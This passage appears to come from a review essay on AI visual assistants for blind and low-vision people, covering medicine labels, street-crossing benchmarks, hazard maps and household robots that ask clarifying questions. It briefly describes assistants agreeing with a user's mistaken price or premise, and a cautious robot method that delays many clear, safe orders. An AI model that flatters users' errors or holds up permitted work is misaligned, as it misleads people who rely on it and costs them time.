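Some mistakes are discovered only through their effects. One respondent in the survey by Garg and colleagues became suspicious because a prescription was taking far too long to finish, and called the pharmacy, which suggests that the person had already been taking the medicine incorrectly. Another used the wrong variety of lotion and didn't know it had left a white cast on their skin until someone mentioned it. Both accounts are self-reported, without medical records, and neither describes an injury.

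The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms from AI, adds little. Its *Incident 830* concerns blind people's problems with accessibility overlays, programs that companies add to their websites to make them easier for disabled people to use. According to the entry, these overlays often mislabel content and interfere with screen readers, the software that reads a page aloud. The entry is based on a single *Financial Times* investigation from April 2024, which includes the experience of Jakob Rosin, a prominent member of Estonia's blind community. The "navigation issues" in the entry's title are problems getting around a website, and the incident involves no camera, pointing gesture or physical injury.

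The AI Incident Database's *Blind people* page lists no other incident. This is weak evidence that camera assistants are safe, because the database depends on published reports, and a person who takes the wrong tablet at home may never find out, let alone tell a journalist. Researchers have measured many errors and users have reported some near misses, but these sources document no injuries.

### How Be My AI users steered the answers

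In *Say It My Way*, 11 blind people used Be My AI in five laboratory tasks and then for 10 days in their own lives, which gave 418 interactions in all. The median interaction had three turns and the longest had 21. The app's replies were more than ten times as long as what the users typed or dictated.

In 286 of the 363 diary interactions, people got what they needed quickly, typically in two rounds. Another 53 were short and unsuccessful, often because the photograph didn't include the necessary information. The remaining 24 were long conversations with mixed results, including one in which a woman needed ten rounds to find the ranch dressing in her fridge.

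Participants decided for themselves what counted as success, which probably makes the app seem more successful than it was. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues noticed that a few people had accepted wrong readings of things they couldn't easily check, such as microwave panels and washing-machine knobs.

The researchers had taught the participants several ways of steering the app and asked them to experiment, but the participants mostly asked plain questions. One woman compared this to googling. When they did try to steer, the simplest method was to limit the answer to one item, leaving out its surroundings, with a request that began "Tell me only about". Many also broke a task into parts. To find a box of food, one participant asked which shelf it was on, how far along it was, and whether it was behind something else.

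Stating the goal took more getting used to. In the laboratory, one participant first asked how many grams of protein a food contained. After some guidance, she said, "I follow a low carb diet. Is this a good food for me?" Two others doubted they would ever bother to tell the app their goal, but both later named doing so as a favourite technique. One of them found that Be My AI retained the goal when he sent more photographs in the same conversation, which saved him a lot of time.

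Describing an object's appearance was less practical. Ten of the 11 participants liked the idea in the laboratory, but it appeared in only 6.6% of diary interactions. It worked for a man who knew that his hand sanitiser had a blue cap, but people who have never seen their own keyring may be unable to describe how it looks.

One participant found a better way to identify a bottle. She told the app that her next photograph would show her touching it, and asked whether to move left, right, up or down. Her hand gave the app a fixed point in the picture that she could also feel. Another participant explained that she was blind and couldn't see what was in the frame. The app then described where things were relative to each other rather than to the edges of the photograph.

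Participants also challenged answers that sounded wrong. When Be My AI said a dog bed cost $699.90, a man asked if the price was actually $69.99, and the app corrected the price. It is unclear whether the app processed the picture again or just repeated his figure. If the woman with the tablets asks, "Doesn't it say 100 mg?", a compliant assistant may say yes whatever is on the box. She would learn more by taking a new photograph and asking what the dose is.

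### Should the assistant ask for the goal first?

Several people in the VisionPal study wanted the app to find out what they wanted to focus on before it described anything. One suggested that it begin by asking "What do you want to focus on?" and then help the user centre the target in the picture. Another participant, who started only six conversations in 26 entries, preferred other apps because they gave her more information and, she said, "I don't have to prompt it nearly as much".

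These wishes are partly compatible. She objected to having to extract the information, and if the app had asked one good question, she might have had to ask several fewer. But she would still have had to reply, which is a nuisance in public.

Asking every time would be wasteful. In 176 of the 551 VisionPal entries, or about a third, the user asked nothing after the first description. Some of those users had given up because of a bad photograph or a refusal, but others had heard all they needed. With Be My AI, 38 of the 363 diary interactions ended after the first description, and nearly all of those users had got what they wanted.

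However, unwanted description wastes users' time. The 160 words of replies in a typical Be My AI diary interaction take about a minute to hear at an ordinary speaking pace, though many screen-reader users listen much faster. Suppose it takes five seconds for the device to ask the user's goal and get a reply, and an answer focused on that goal saves thirty seconds. Asking then saves time overall if it helps in more than one case in six. These timings are illustrative, but they suggest that a short question could be worthwhile even if most people didn't need it.

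A simpler solution is to let the user ask a question before taking the photograph. The version of Be My AI in the study didn't allow this. One participant wanted to ask how much protein a product contained and skip "all this other stuff that I don't really care about". If the assistant accepts a question with the picture, it doesn't have to ask what the user wants to know. It can then ask its own questions only when a picture comes without one or the request is still unclear.

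Some people wanted even less conversation when they were rushed. A man getting ready to go out said he would have been happy with a "hurry button" and being told only that his clothes had no stain. A woman looking for her television remote only needed to hear that it wasn't in the picture, so she could take another.

For medicine, the assistant would need to know more than the woman's goal. It would also need to know which box she is holding and when she took her last tablet, and a hurry button shouldn't stop it from asking.

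### The proposed "visual assistant" behaviours

The VisionPal researchers think that models are much better at describing pictures than at helping someone do something. They propose nine behaviours that together make up what they call the "visual assistant" skill, based on their own findings and on earlier research, including work on how sighted helpers assist blind people remotely. Four of them bear directly on vague requests:

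- The assistant asks for the user's goal or infers it, repeats it back, and then gives only the information that matters for it.
- It agrees with the user early on how much detail to give and which signals to use, such as touching an object.
- It gives camera instructions that a blind person can follow, for example to turn a can slowly until a sound plays.
- It says how sure it is and admits what it can't tell.

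The researchers haven't tested whether a model that does these things makes fewer mistakes. Repeating the goal back seems the most promising, because it can expose a misunderstanding before the assistant answers. If the assistant says, "You want to know if you can take another of the blood-pressure tablets in your hand," the woman will realise that she has picked up the wrong box. Saying only "You want to know if you can take this" wouldn't help her notice the mistake.

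Giving only relevant information is riskier. If her stated goal is to take a painkiller, a strict filter might leave out the blood-pressure tablets, which she needs to hear about. Participants in the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues wanted to know about nearby hazards when they were looking for something, because someone reaching for an object can knock over a drink. The filter should let warnings like these through even if the user didn't ask for them.

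The advice on uncertainty is good when a blind user can follow it. In one of the researchers' examples, the assistant is moderately confident that some fruit is ripe and suggests checking its softness and smell. In another, it describes what appears to be a chocolate cake and tells the user to check the label for allergens, but she may well have opened the app because she can't read the label.

People also disagree about whether they want to hear how confident an app is. Some of the people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed thought that a figure such as 80% would help them decide when to find a human reader. One participant said that an app can't calculate its accuracy without comparing its output to the original document. That is true of a single answer, but developers can test an app on thousands of labels they have already read and check whether the answers it rates at 80% are right about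 80% of the time. Another participant just wanted the app to work and had no time for explanations.

Zandi and colleagues list similar behaviours in their survey, but they want assistants to stick to verifiable visual facts and not speculate. The VisionPal researchers also want best guesses with a caveat, as did a participant who got no answer about someone's eye colour. The choice should depend on how much harm a wrong guess could do. A wrong guess about eye colour does little harm, and the user may prefer a guess to no answer. If the dose on a medicine box is blurred, the assistant should ask for another photograph, and if that one is blurred too, it should say that it can't read the dose.

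## Walking guidance and street crossing

If a photograph of the dose on a medicine box is blurred, the user can take another, but a traffic light may well change in the meantime. Suppose the woman with the tablets walks to the pharmacy in her smart glasses to buy more painkillers. At a corner where two roads meet, she asks, "Can I go now?" The assistant has to work out which road she wants to cross, find the signal for that road, look for turning cars, and answer before conditions change.

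Further on she points and asks, "Is it that way?" The answer now also depends on which way she is facing. If the pharmacy is on her left when the glasses take the picture, and she turns 90 degrees to the right while she waits, it is behind her when she hears "on your left". The camera also turns with her head, not her feet. If she turns her head to listen for traffic, the middle of the picture no longer shows where her next step will take her.

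### What a delay costs in metres

The distance a person covers while waiting is her speed multiplied by the delay. At a walking speed of 1.2 metres a second, three seconds of dialogue is:

1.2 × 3 = 3.6 metres

On a road seven metres wide, that takes her from the kerb to just past the middle. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 42 metres in the same time. If she veers by ten degrees, she also ends up about 60 centimetres off course.

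A question, a reply and an answer will probably take more than three seconds. GazePointAR took seven and a half seconds just to answer, long enough to walk nine metres. Even if the user stands still, a "yes" that was true when the camera took the picture can be false by the time she hears it.

Walking is also risky for blind people even when no AI is involved. Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, cite surveys in which about 40% of legally blind people had an accident or fall at least once a month. *Efficacy of electronic travel aids for the blind and visually impaired* cites a survey of over 300 people in which 13% injured their heads at least monthly and 7% fell at least monthly. The first figure may be higher because it covers a wider range of accidents. Neither source attributes the accidents to bad advice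 from a device, so the figures describe everyday dangers that an assistant should reduce, not harm that assistants cause.

### VIABench and the right moment to speak

*VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests walking guidance largely on first-person videos that blind and low-vision people posted on YouTube, Bilibili and Douyin. These 530 videos make up about 44 of the benchmark's 47 hours, and they include the covered lenses, odd angles and bad exposures that the pointing tests mostly lack. Sighted annotators acting as blind users filmed another 231 videos, but only for a separate task in which the model guides someone step by step.

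The main task is for the assistant to speak without being asked. Annotators marked every moment in the videos when an assistant should speak and wrote down what it should say. They sorted these moments into 21 categories and gave each a time window. For an obstacle, the window opens as soon as a warning would be useful and closes when the obstacle is gone or the user can no longer avoid it.

Most warnings concern things about 1.5 to 2 metres ahead of the user and within half a metre on either side. They also cover things further away that will cross her path. If she drifts off course or steps outside the crosswalk, the model should tell her at once. It should not mention a traffic light too early, because a light that is green while she is still at a distance may be red when she reaches the kerb.

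A model gets no credit for a reminder outside the window. If it speaks in time, GPT-5 compares its words with the annotator's and gives them a grade from 0 to 1. The score is the average grade over all the marked moments:

score = 100 × (sum of the grades) / (number of marked moments)

A missed moment is graded 0, so a score of 20 could mean perfect reminders a fifth of the time or half-right reminders two fifths of the time.

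The table gives the four categories most closely related to crossing a road, the average for all 21 categories, and a separate score for answering users' questions.

| | Staying on the crosswalk | Drifting off course | Completing a crossing | Pedestrian signal | All reminders | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 47.5 | 8.7 | 21.9 | 62.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.0 | 21.0 | 48.8 | 28.7 | 21.3 | 58.8 |
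| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 4.4 | 41.3 | 13.3 | 19.2 | 56.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 11.7 | 2.4 | 27.5 | 17.0 | 18.5 | 39.5 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 41.7 | 3.0 | 32.7 | 10.4 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| LiveCC | 0.3 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 37.1 |

The signal task is the closest to a user asking "Can I go now?", and the best model in the benchmark scored 28.7 on it. On the crosswalk task, a small open model scored far higher than GPT-5 and Gemini, which looks odd. Judging from the percentages Liu and colleagues report for the open models, that category has only about 41 marked moments, so I would not give the ranking much weight.

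Drift was hard for every model. The commercial models received one frame at a time, and a single frame can't show movement. The open models also received earlier frames but did worse. In a second test, Liu and colleagues gave the open models the 32 frames just before each warning was due, so the models no longer had to decide when to warn. The best score for drift was only 9.5, compared with 68.2 for describing entrances and exits.

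LiveCC's results show why timing alone is a poor measure. It spoke inside 75.8% of the windows, but mainly because it talked almost constantly, and its average score was 3.1. The scoring doesn't penalize needless remarks, so the table doesn't show how often the other models would have bothered the user with them.

Models did much better when someone asked a question, such as what colour the traffic light was. But those scores cover every kind of question and don't penalise slow replies, so a correct answer about a light that changed five seconds ago would still get full marks.

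In one question, a user on a fixed staircase mistakes it for an escalator, asks, "Why isn't this escalator moving?" and wonders if the power is out. InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B accepted the mistake and suggested that the escalator might be out of service. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly told the user that these were stairs. GPT-5 then advised moving left or right to find an escalator, which could send the user the wrong way, since the annotator had written that the available one was on the right.

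Slow responses are another problem. On one server graphics card, Qwen2.5-VL-7B took about 4.6 seconds to respond to 32 frames and InternVL3.5 took about 15.5. A user walking at 1.2 metres a second would cover 5.5 metres while waiting for the first model and 18.6 metres while waiting for the second. They would reach an obstacle at the far edge of the two-metre warning zone in 1.7 seconds, before either model responded. Developers could shorten the wait by using fewer frames, since cutting them from 32 to 8 barely changed the scores of the models tested.

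These models date from 2024 and 2025, and today's best models are probably more accurate. The benchmark also covers only what a camera can see. Liu and colleagues told annotators to ignore sound, which a blind pedestrian would use at a crossing.

### Checking the route before the walk

Delay matters much less if the computer does its work before anyone leaves home. *Urban Risk-Aware Navigation via VQA-Based Event Maps for People with Low Vision* (Valls, Tyrakowski et al., 2026) uses vision-language models to find hazards in stored street photographs and mark them on a map. It tests five models on 4,874 photographs from 89 cities, judging their answers against people's.

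Two measures matter most. Recall is the share of photographs containing a hazard in which the model reports it. The false-alarm rate is the share of photographs without the hazard in which the model reports it anyway. These are the results for the two strongest models:

| | Qwen-VL: recall | Qwen-VL: false alarms | Gemma-4: recall | Gemma-4: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossings | 86.1% | 16.6% | 53.9% | 3.2% |
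| Stairs | 90.5% | 4.4% | 74.1% | 3.7% |
| Vehicles | 83.9% | 20.1% | 94.1% | 43.0% |

Stairs appear in only 4.1% of the photographs, so more than half of Qwen-VL's stair warnings would be false despite its seemingly excellent result. In 1,000 photographs, about 41 would show stairs. Qwen-VL would find 37 of them, but it would also report stairs in about 42 of the other 959. A user could tolerate these errors on a map, which she can study at her own pace, but would find them tiresome as spoken warnings.

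The models also had to describe the hazards. For these questions, Valls and colleagues use balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on "yes" cases and its accuracy on "no" cases. Guessing gives 50%. When asked whether a vehicle at a crossing was moving, Qwen-VL scored 50%. This isn't surprising, since a still photograph rarely shows movement, but the answer to "Can I go now?" depends on whether vehicles are moving.

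The map combines the hazards in each photograph into a risk score between 0 and 1:

R = 1 − (1 − w₁s₁) × (1 − w₂s₂) × ...

Each hazard has a weight that depends on its type and a severity s that depends on the follow-up answers. Crossings have a weight of 0.6, so a photograph whose only hazard is a crossing scores 0.6 × s. That score is 0.08 ("Safe") with a green pedestrian signal and painted markings, and 0.53 ("Low Risk") with no signal and moving vehicles.

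A blind pedestrian might reasonably object to that second label. The first has a different fault. It calls a crossing "safe" because the signal was green when someone took the photograph, but the light may be red when the user arrives. A map for planning should record that a crossing has a signal and omit the colour, which the user can check on arrival with whatever aid she uses there.

The map divides streets into 40-metre stretches and gives each stretch the score of its worst photograph. Even so, Qwen-VL put 21% of the more dangerous stretches in the two lower risk bands, and Gemma-4 put 23%. In a small user study, 20 people saw a selection of photographs with Qwen-VL's ratings and gave it an average trustworthiness score of 4.1 out of 5. These participants came from the general population and could compare each rating with the picture, but someone who relies on the map because she can't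 see the street can't make that comparison.

Gemma-4 took 2.5 seconds to process each photograph, and Qwen-VL took 23.7 seconds. These times are acceptable for route planning, but in live use a person would walk 3 metres while waiting for Gemma-4 and 28 metres while waiting for Qwen-VL.

### A small model that always gives a distance

A model that runs on the phone doesn't need a connection, which would be useful at a corner with poor reception. In *Small yet Assistive*, Choudhary, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained one to describe scenes for people with low vision, using about 500 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They report 5% coverage for step changes, such as kerbs and stairs, and 66% for moving hazards.

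Coverage is based on a keyword search of the model's descriptions of 458 samples. It is not a detection rate, because the search doesn't establish whether a description is true. A model could gain coverage by mentioning a step that isn't there. It could also correctly omit steps when describing a flat room, so 5% coverage doesn't mean that it missed 95% of the steps.

The changes during training are another reason for caution. After a final round of training on just 50 sample descriptions, the model's coverage of distances rose from 22% to 100%, and its coverage of moving hazards from 17% to 66%. The model more likely learned how such descriptions are worded than suddenly learned to judge distances. In one published example, it places a television, a door and a wall all "approximately 1 meter" away. An AI judge gave the finished model 2.42 out of 10 for accuracy, up from the original model's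 1.09.

Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the distances in the training descriptions are a larger model's visual estimates, not measurements. This is a problem because the six blind and low-vision people in a pilot study by Kim and colleagues preferred clear directions and distances in metres or steps to general warnings such as "watch out for cars". A specific distance is only better than a general warning if it is roughly right. If the device says the kerb is one metre ahead when it is half a metre away, the user will step off it while she thinks she still has room.

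The training also penalized phrases such as "appears to be" and "I cannot". This shortens the descriptions, but it makes the model less likely to say that it can't see the kerb.

On a mid-range Samsung phone, the model took 27.1 seconds to process a frame, long enough to walk more than 32 metres. The same model took 1.7 seconds on a cloud graphics card, so the phone causes much of the delay. Choudhary and colleagues say the system is not yet reliable enough for blind people to navigate safely on their own. They plan to collect more examples of stairs, kerbs and moving hazards, which were rare in their training videos.

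### Alerts that interrupt

If a cyclist turns into a user's path while her device is describing a shop window, the description should stop. *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization* (2026), a news report on Bioengineer.org, covers a review in *Biomedical Engineering Letters* that found major commercial systems lack this ability, which it calls a safety-first hazard interrupt. The review also found no reliability cues to show how far the user should trust each answer, and it proposes a framework in which the device adapts to the task.

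Finding that products lack both features doesn't show how much they would help, though both sound sensible. An interrupt's usefulness depends on its detector. One that went off for every vehicle Gemma-4 reported would go off in about 70% of the street photographs, partly because parked and distant vehicles are so common. The user would soon ignore it or turn it off.

The warning zone in VIABench suggests a better rule, which is to interrupt the user only for things that are close to her or on course to cross her path. The second condition is essential for cars, because a warning given when a car is two metres away comes too late. But it requires the system to judge movement, and Qwen-VL could not tell from a photograph whether a car was moving.

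The wording of an interrupt has to account for both where the user is and what is coming. "Stop" is good advice at the kerb, but halfway across the road it could leave her standing in front of a car.

Even a useful alert competes with other sounds. Zandi and colleagues attribute the lasting success of canes and guide dogs partly to leaving the user's hearing free. A blind pedestrian can use the sound of traffic alongside her to stay oriented, and she can hear things outside the camera's view. Constant alerts from electronic aids can make people navigate worse.

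### Mobilio's beeps

Mobilio, a phone app developed at Harvard, guides people with continuous beeps instead of relying on speech alone. *A Smartphone Navigation App for People with Blindness and Low Vision*, an August 2026 release from Harvard's engineering school, describes how it works. The app combines the phone's camera, GPS, motion sensors and, if the phone has one, laser distance sensor. A vision model trained on pictures from a pedestrian's viewpoint identifies pavements, crosswalks and roads, and the app plans a path through them.

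The beeps seem to come from the left or right to show the user which way to steer. As she walks, the app measures how closely she follows them and adjusts the sounds and their pitch to suit her. This works better than conversation for a moving user because she doesn't have to speak or wait for a sentence to end, and if one beep sends her slightly too far, she can correct her course at the next. She also doesn't have to work out whose left is meant, because the sound has a direction.

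The researchers recruited 14 volunteers from a centre for the blind in Massachusetts. Each volunteer used a white cane and completed the tasks once with Google Maps and once with Mobilio. With Mobilio, they finished an outdoor route about 13% faster and touched obstacles on an indoor course about 41% less often than with Google Maps. Harvard SEAS also reports that the app guided people to their destination about as reliably as a human guide.

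This is better evidence than a benchmark score because the researchers measured what happened when blind and low-vision people moved around with the device. Contacts with obstacles on a test course resemble the events that cause injuries, though they are not injuries themselves.

Google Maps doesn't warn of obstacles, so the indoor result mainly shows that a cane with obstacle guidance works better than one without it. Participants didn't try a version that gave the same guidance in speech, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from the beeps. The study had only fourteen volunteers, all from one centre, and the release gives no separate result for crossing roads.

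Beeps can't convey much information either. A device can use them to guide the woman along the pavement, but not to tell her that the pharmacy has closed or ask which entrance she wants. It should probably use beeps for steering and save speech for when she stops.

### When to ask a walking user

Neither VIABench nor the Mobilio trial tested clarifying questions, so the following advice is an inference from the measured delays and errors. It starts from the rule for the medicine boxes, which was to ask when:

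(p − r) × H > c

As before, p is the chance of a wrong guess, H is the harm it would do, and c is the burden of asking. For the boxes, r covered only misunderstood replies, but in the street it must also include the chance that the situation changes during the exchange.

Suppose again that p is 20% and that the assistant misunderstands 5% of replies. The woman is already in the road, and there is a 25% chance that a gap in the traffic closes while she and the assistant are talking. The chance that the answer is wrong after asking is then:

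r = 1 − (0.95 × 0.75) ≈ 29%

This is higher than the original 20%, so p − r is negative and asking makes things worse. The greater the possible harm, the stronger the case against asking, whereas with the medicine boxes higher stakes always favoured a question. These figures are illustrative and ignore the shorter delay before the device answers without asking. But they show why a rule such as "ask whenever it's dangerous" would fail in traffic.

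The best time for the assistant to ask questions is before the user sets out, when a ten-second exchange may only delay the trip slightly. It can ask which branch of the pharmacy the user means, whether they want a route without steps, and which warning sounds they prefer. A hazard map is also most useful at this point, as long as it doesn't mark a crossing as safe based on an old green light.

If a user walking on the pavement asks "Is it that way?" and two side streets lie roughly where she is pointing, the assistant can often suggest that she stop, then ask which one she means. It should suggest stopping only where that is safe, and it should recheck which way she is facing before it gives a direction.

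At the kerb, a question is useful if it settles something the camera can't show, such as "Do you want to cross the road in front of you or the one on your right?" The answer matters because the signal for one road may be green while the other is red. The user knows which road she wants to cross, and the worst likely result of asking is that she misses one green light. After she replies, the assistant should check the signal again, because the earlier image is out of date. This removes most of the extra risk from the delay, provided the assistant then answers quickly.

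But her reply only identifies the road she means. It doesn't help the assistant read the signal or notice a turning car, and the test results for both are poor. If the assistant isn't sure, it should tell her that it can't judge whether the road is clear. It should not tell her she can go just because the light is green. It may have to refuse to guide her forward, as a guide dog can, or leave the crossing to a human helper whose rules allow it.

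Once she is in the roadway, the assistant shouldn't start a conversation. If she asks "Is it that way?" halfway across, the most useful reply is a short correction towards the far kerb, or a beep from that direction. Either one works only if the device can locate the kerb. With drift scores between 2 and 21, the models in the table can't support such corrections, and Mobilio's steering would need to be tested on crossings first. If the device loses track of the crossing, a distinct sound that she has learned beforehand, rather than a spoken sentence, could signal that she should rely on her cane and the traffic noise.

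Researchers could test much of this without putting anyone in danger. They could mark out a crossing in an empty car park, play recorded traffic, and have blind participants cross with an assistant that asks its questions at the kerb, halfway over or not at all. They should measure how far people drift and how long they spend between the kerbs, since a badly timed question would keep people in a real road for longer.

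## Household robots that ask when they are unsure

A kitchen robot can stand still while it waits for an answer, so asking a question is much less risky there than asking a person who is halfway across a road. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a method for deciding when such a robot should ask. In the paper's main example, the robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when it can see a plastic bowl and a metal one. The metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire.

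KnowNo lets the user choose a success rate, such as 85%, and guarantees that the robot will plan correctly at least that often. The guarantee is mathematically sound, but it treats every failure alike and depends on conditions that a home may not meet.

### How conformal prediction sets the threshold

A language model first writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that step's score. Comparing letters avoids a bias against long sentences, which get lower probabilities than short ones. For the bowls, the scores are:

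- Put the plastic bowl in the microwave: 0.44
- Put the metal bowl in the microwave: 0.41
- Put the plastic bowl in the recycling bin: 0.08
- Put the metal bowl in the landfill bin: 0.03

A robot that always took the top-scoring option would choose the plastic bowl, even though its score is only slightly higher. To decide whether the margin is big enough to act without asking, a robot needs a measure of how reliable the scores are, since language models are often overconfident. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for working this out from past tasks with known answers, called the calibration set.

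For each past task, the software calculates

s = 1 − f(correct action)

where f is the model's score for an action. A high s means that the model gave the correct action a low score. The software sorts the values of s from smallest to largest. If there are N past tasks and the user accepts a failure rate of ε, it picks the value in position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. This value is q̂. In a new task, the robot keeps every action that meets the threshold:

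f(action) ≥ 1 − q̂

If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the user. The guarantee is:

P(the correct action is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

Suppose the model gave the correct actions in nine past tasks scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15. The user accepts a 20% failure rate, so k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8. The eighth smallest s is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, so the threshold is 0.35. Both microwave options pass, so the robot asks, "Which one, plastic or metal?" If the user had said "the plastic bowl" and the scores had been 0.90 and 0.04, only one option would have passed, and the robot would have acted without asking.

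If the new task comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its s is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten values are sorted. In eight of those places, s is no higher than q̂, so the correct action passes the threshold at least 80% of the time.

A lower failure rate means more questions. At 10%, the threshold in this example drops to 0.15. At 5%, k is 10, but there are only nine past tasks, so the robot has to keep every option and always ask. In general, a failure rate of ε needs at least 1/ε − 1 past tasks. For the two medicine boxes, asking was worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake was above 0.1%. A guarantee at that level would take at least 999 past tasks. With exactly 999, the threshold would be the lowest score the model had given to any correct action, so the robot would ask almost every time.

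The 80% in the example is also an average over all the sets of nine tasks someone might collect, and an unlucky set could do worse. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 tasks and a stricter threshold, which gives a 99% chance that the set they collected reaches the promised rate. Labelling took them about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks.

### Success rates and help saved

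In a simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls in response to vague orders, such as to move "a few blocks". KnowNo came closer overall to the target success rate of 85% than the other methods did. One of these, Simple Set, adds up the options' scores, starting with the highest, until they reach a chosen total, and asks for help if that takes more than one option. KnowNo needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set to achieve the same success rate.

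The researchers also tested real robots. One sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, with a target of 75%. The other picked up and put away objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%.

| | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food: KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food: Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food: never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% |
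| Kitchen: KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen: Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen: never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking was clearly helpful. KnowNo asked 14 percentage points less often than Simple Set in both tests, but it still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting trials. Many of the tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot in an ordinary home would probably ask less often.

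The guarantee covers only the plan, and the arm can still fail to carry it out. In the kitchen, the robot planned correctly 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, which could reasonably disappoint a user who had asked for 85%.

A poor model doesn't break the guarantee. GPT-3.5 tended to favour options D and E whatever they were, but with KnowNo its plans still met the 85% target. It needed help with 86% of the tasks, compared with 67% for the main model, PaLM-2L. This is useful because a bad model takes more of the user's time instead of causing more mistakes. Both models are now old, and a better one should need less help. *CoFineLLM* (2025) attributes much of the excessive asking to training that ignores uncertainty, and reduces the number of questions by training the model to leave fewer options in the set.

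### What the guarantee leaves out

A robot can meet a target for average accuracy and still do badly on one group of tasks. Suppose 80 of every 100 orders are easy and the robot gets 95% of them right, while the other 20 involve the microwave and it gets 45% of those right. The total is 76 + 9 = 85 correct, which meets the target, even though the robot gets most of the microwave orders wrong.

The new tasks must also resemble the ones used for calibration. A calibration set of orders from sighted people might contain few uses of "this one", which a blind user may say often. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its calibration tasks from the person it will work for. That would help, but someone would have to label hundreds of orders, and the tasks could change soon afterwards, for example if the household bought a metal bowl.

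KnowNo also counts a ruined bowl and a fire as one failure each. At a target of 85%, the robot may fail 15 times in 100, and the guarantee holds even if all 15 failures are fires. A user could set the target to 99.9% to prevent fires, but would then also have to answer questions about minor problems such as a cold dinner.

Even the question about the bowls is a little odd, because "Plastic or metal?" presents a dangerous option as a matter of taste. If the user says "metal" by mistake, the robot will treat that as the correct action, because KnowNo has no separate way to refuse an order. The robot would do better to say that the metal bowl isn't safe in the microwave and offer to use the plastic one.

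Finally, the guarantee holds only if the robot has an accurate description of the scene and the user's replies are correct. If a bowl or medicine box is outside the picture, the robot could have only one option and no reason to ask. The robot could also misunderstand a reply. In the kitchen test, it asked about 67 tasks in 100. If it misunderstood one reply in ten, up to 6.7 more tasks would go wrong, and the share of correct plans could fall from 87% to about 80%, below the target. This is a serious concern for people whose speech is hard for software to recognise.

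### Weighing errors by harm

Conformal risk control is one way to avoid counting all mistakes equally. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), a paper on generating controllers from written requirements, explains the method. The developer gives each outcome a loss between 0 and 1 instead of marking it right or wrong. The method then picks the least cautious setting that keeps the average loss below a chosen limit, after correcting for the number of past tasks.

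Suppose a fire has a loss of 1, a ruined bowl has a loss of 0.02, and the limit on average loss per task is 0.01. The limit would allow a ruined bowl in half of all tasks, but a fire in only one task in 100. That is better than treating the two alike, but nobody would accept a fire every 100 tasks. A much lower limit would again need a very large calibration set. *CORA* (2026) uses the same approach to limit the rate of harmful actions by AI agents that operate phones.

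A different approach is to drop the guarantee and compare the expected harm of each response, as in the rule for the medicine boxes. *PACT* (2026) trains a robot to ask when its estimated need for help exceeds the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error, which is the same rule rearranged. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, adds refusal. The method estimates how likely an order is to be clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, and uses this table of losses:

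| | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot is 90% sure that an order is clear, and the other 10% is the chance that it is unsafe. The expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2 for carrying it out, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 for asking, and 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for refusing, so the robot should ask. If the other 10% is instead the chance that the order is ambiguous, the expected loss is 0.5 for carrying it out and 0.9 for asking, so the robot should go ahead. The robot is equally sure in both cases, so only the possible harm changes the decision, as with the medicine and the juice.

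CATWAY estimates the probabilities by having a language model classify the order ten times and then rate its ambiguity, impossibility and risk. It combines the results using a statistical formula fitted to 432 labelled household orders. The ratings are needed because the ten answers were unanimous for 74% to 98% of the orders, depending on the model. With those answers alone, two of the six versions tested never carried out a clear order without asking.

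Derner compared CATWAY with a conformal rule modelled on KnowNo and with simple prompts. The table gives the average loss per order for household orders, orders to an assembly arm and a delivery robot, and a set of smart-home navigation orders from other researchers.

| | Household | Other robots | Navigation | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 | 11 |
| Conformal rule | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 10 |
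| Prompt that states the losses | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 | 1 |
| Prompt that doesn't | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 | 1 |

CATWAY did best on the household orders, but its advantage over the conformal rule there was statistically significant for only two of the six versions. The methods did about equally well on the other two sets. That is a good result for the conformal rule, because its guarantee no longer applied to those orders and the comparison used losses it wasn't designed to reduce.

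Neither method carried out any of the 142 unsafe orders. CATWAY also kept refusing when a scripted user replied, "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." Zero errors in 142 orders is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2% for each method.

CATWAY's caution meant that it carried out only 72% of the clear household orders straight away, compared with 92% for the simplest prompt. All the tests used written descriptions, so they don't show what would happen if a camera mistook a metal bowl for a ceramic one. The losses also reflect preferences, and a user who finds replying exhausting might choose quite different ones.

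### Robots that follow a pointing finger

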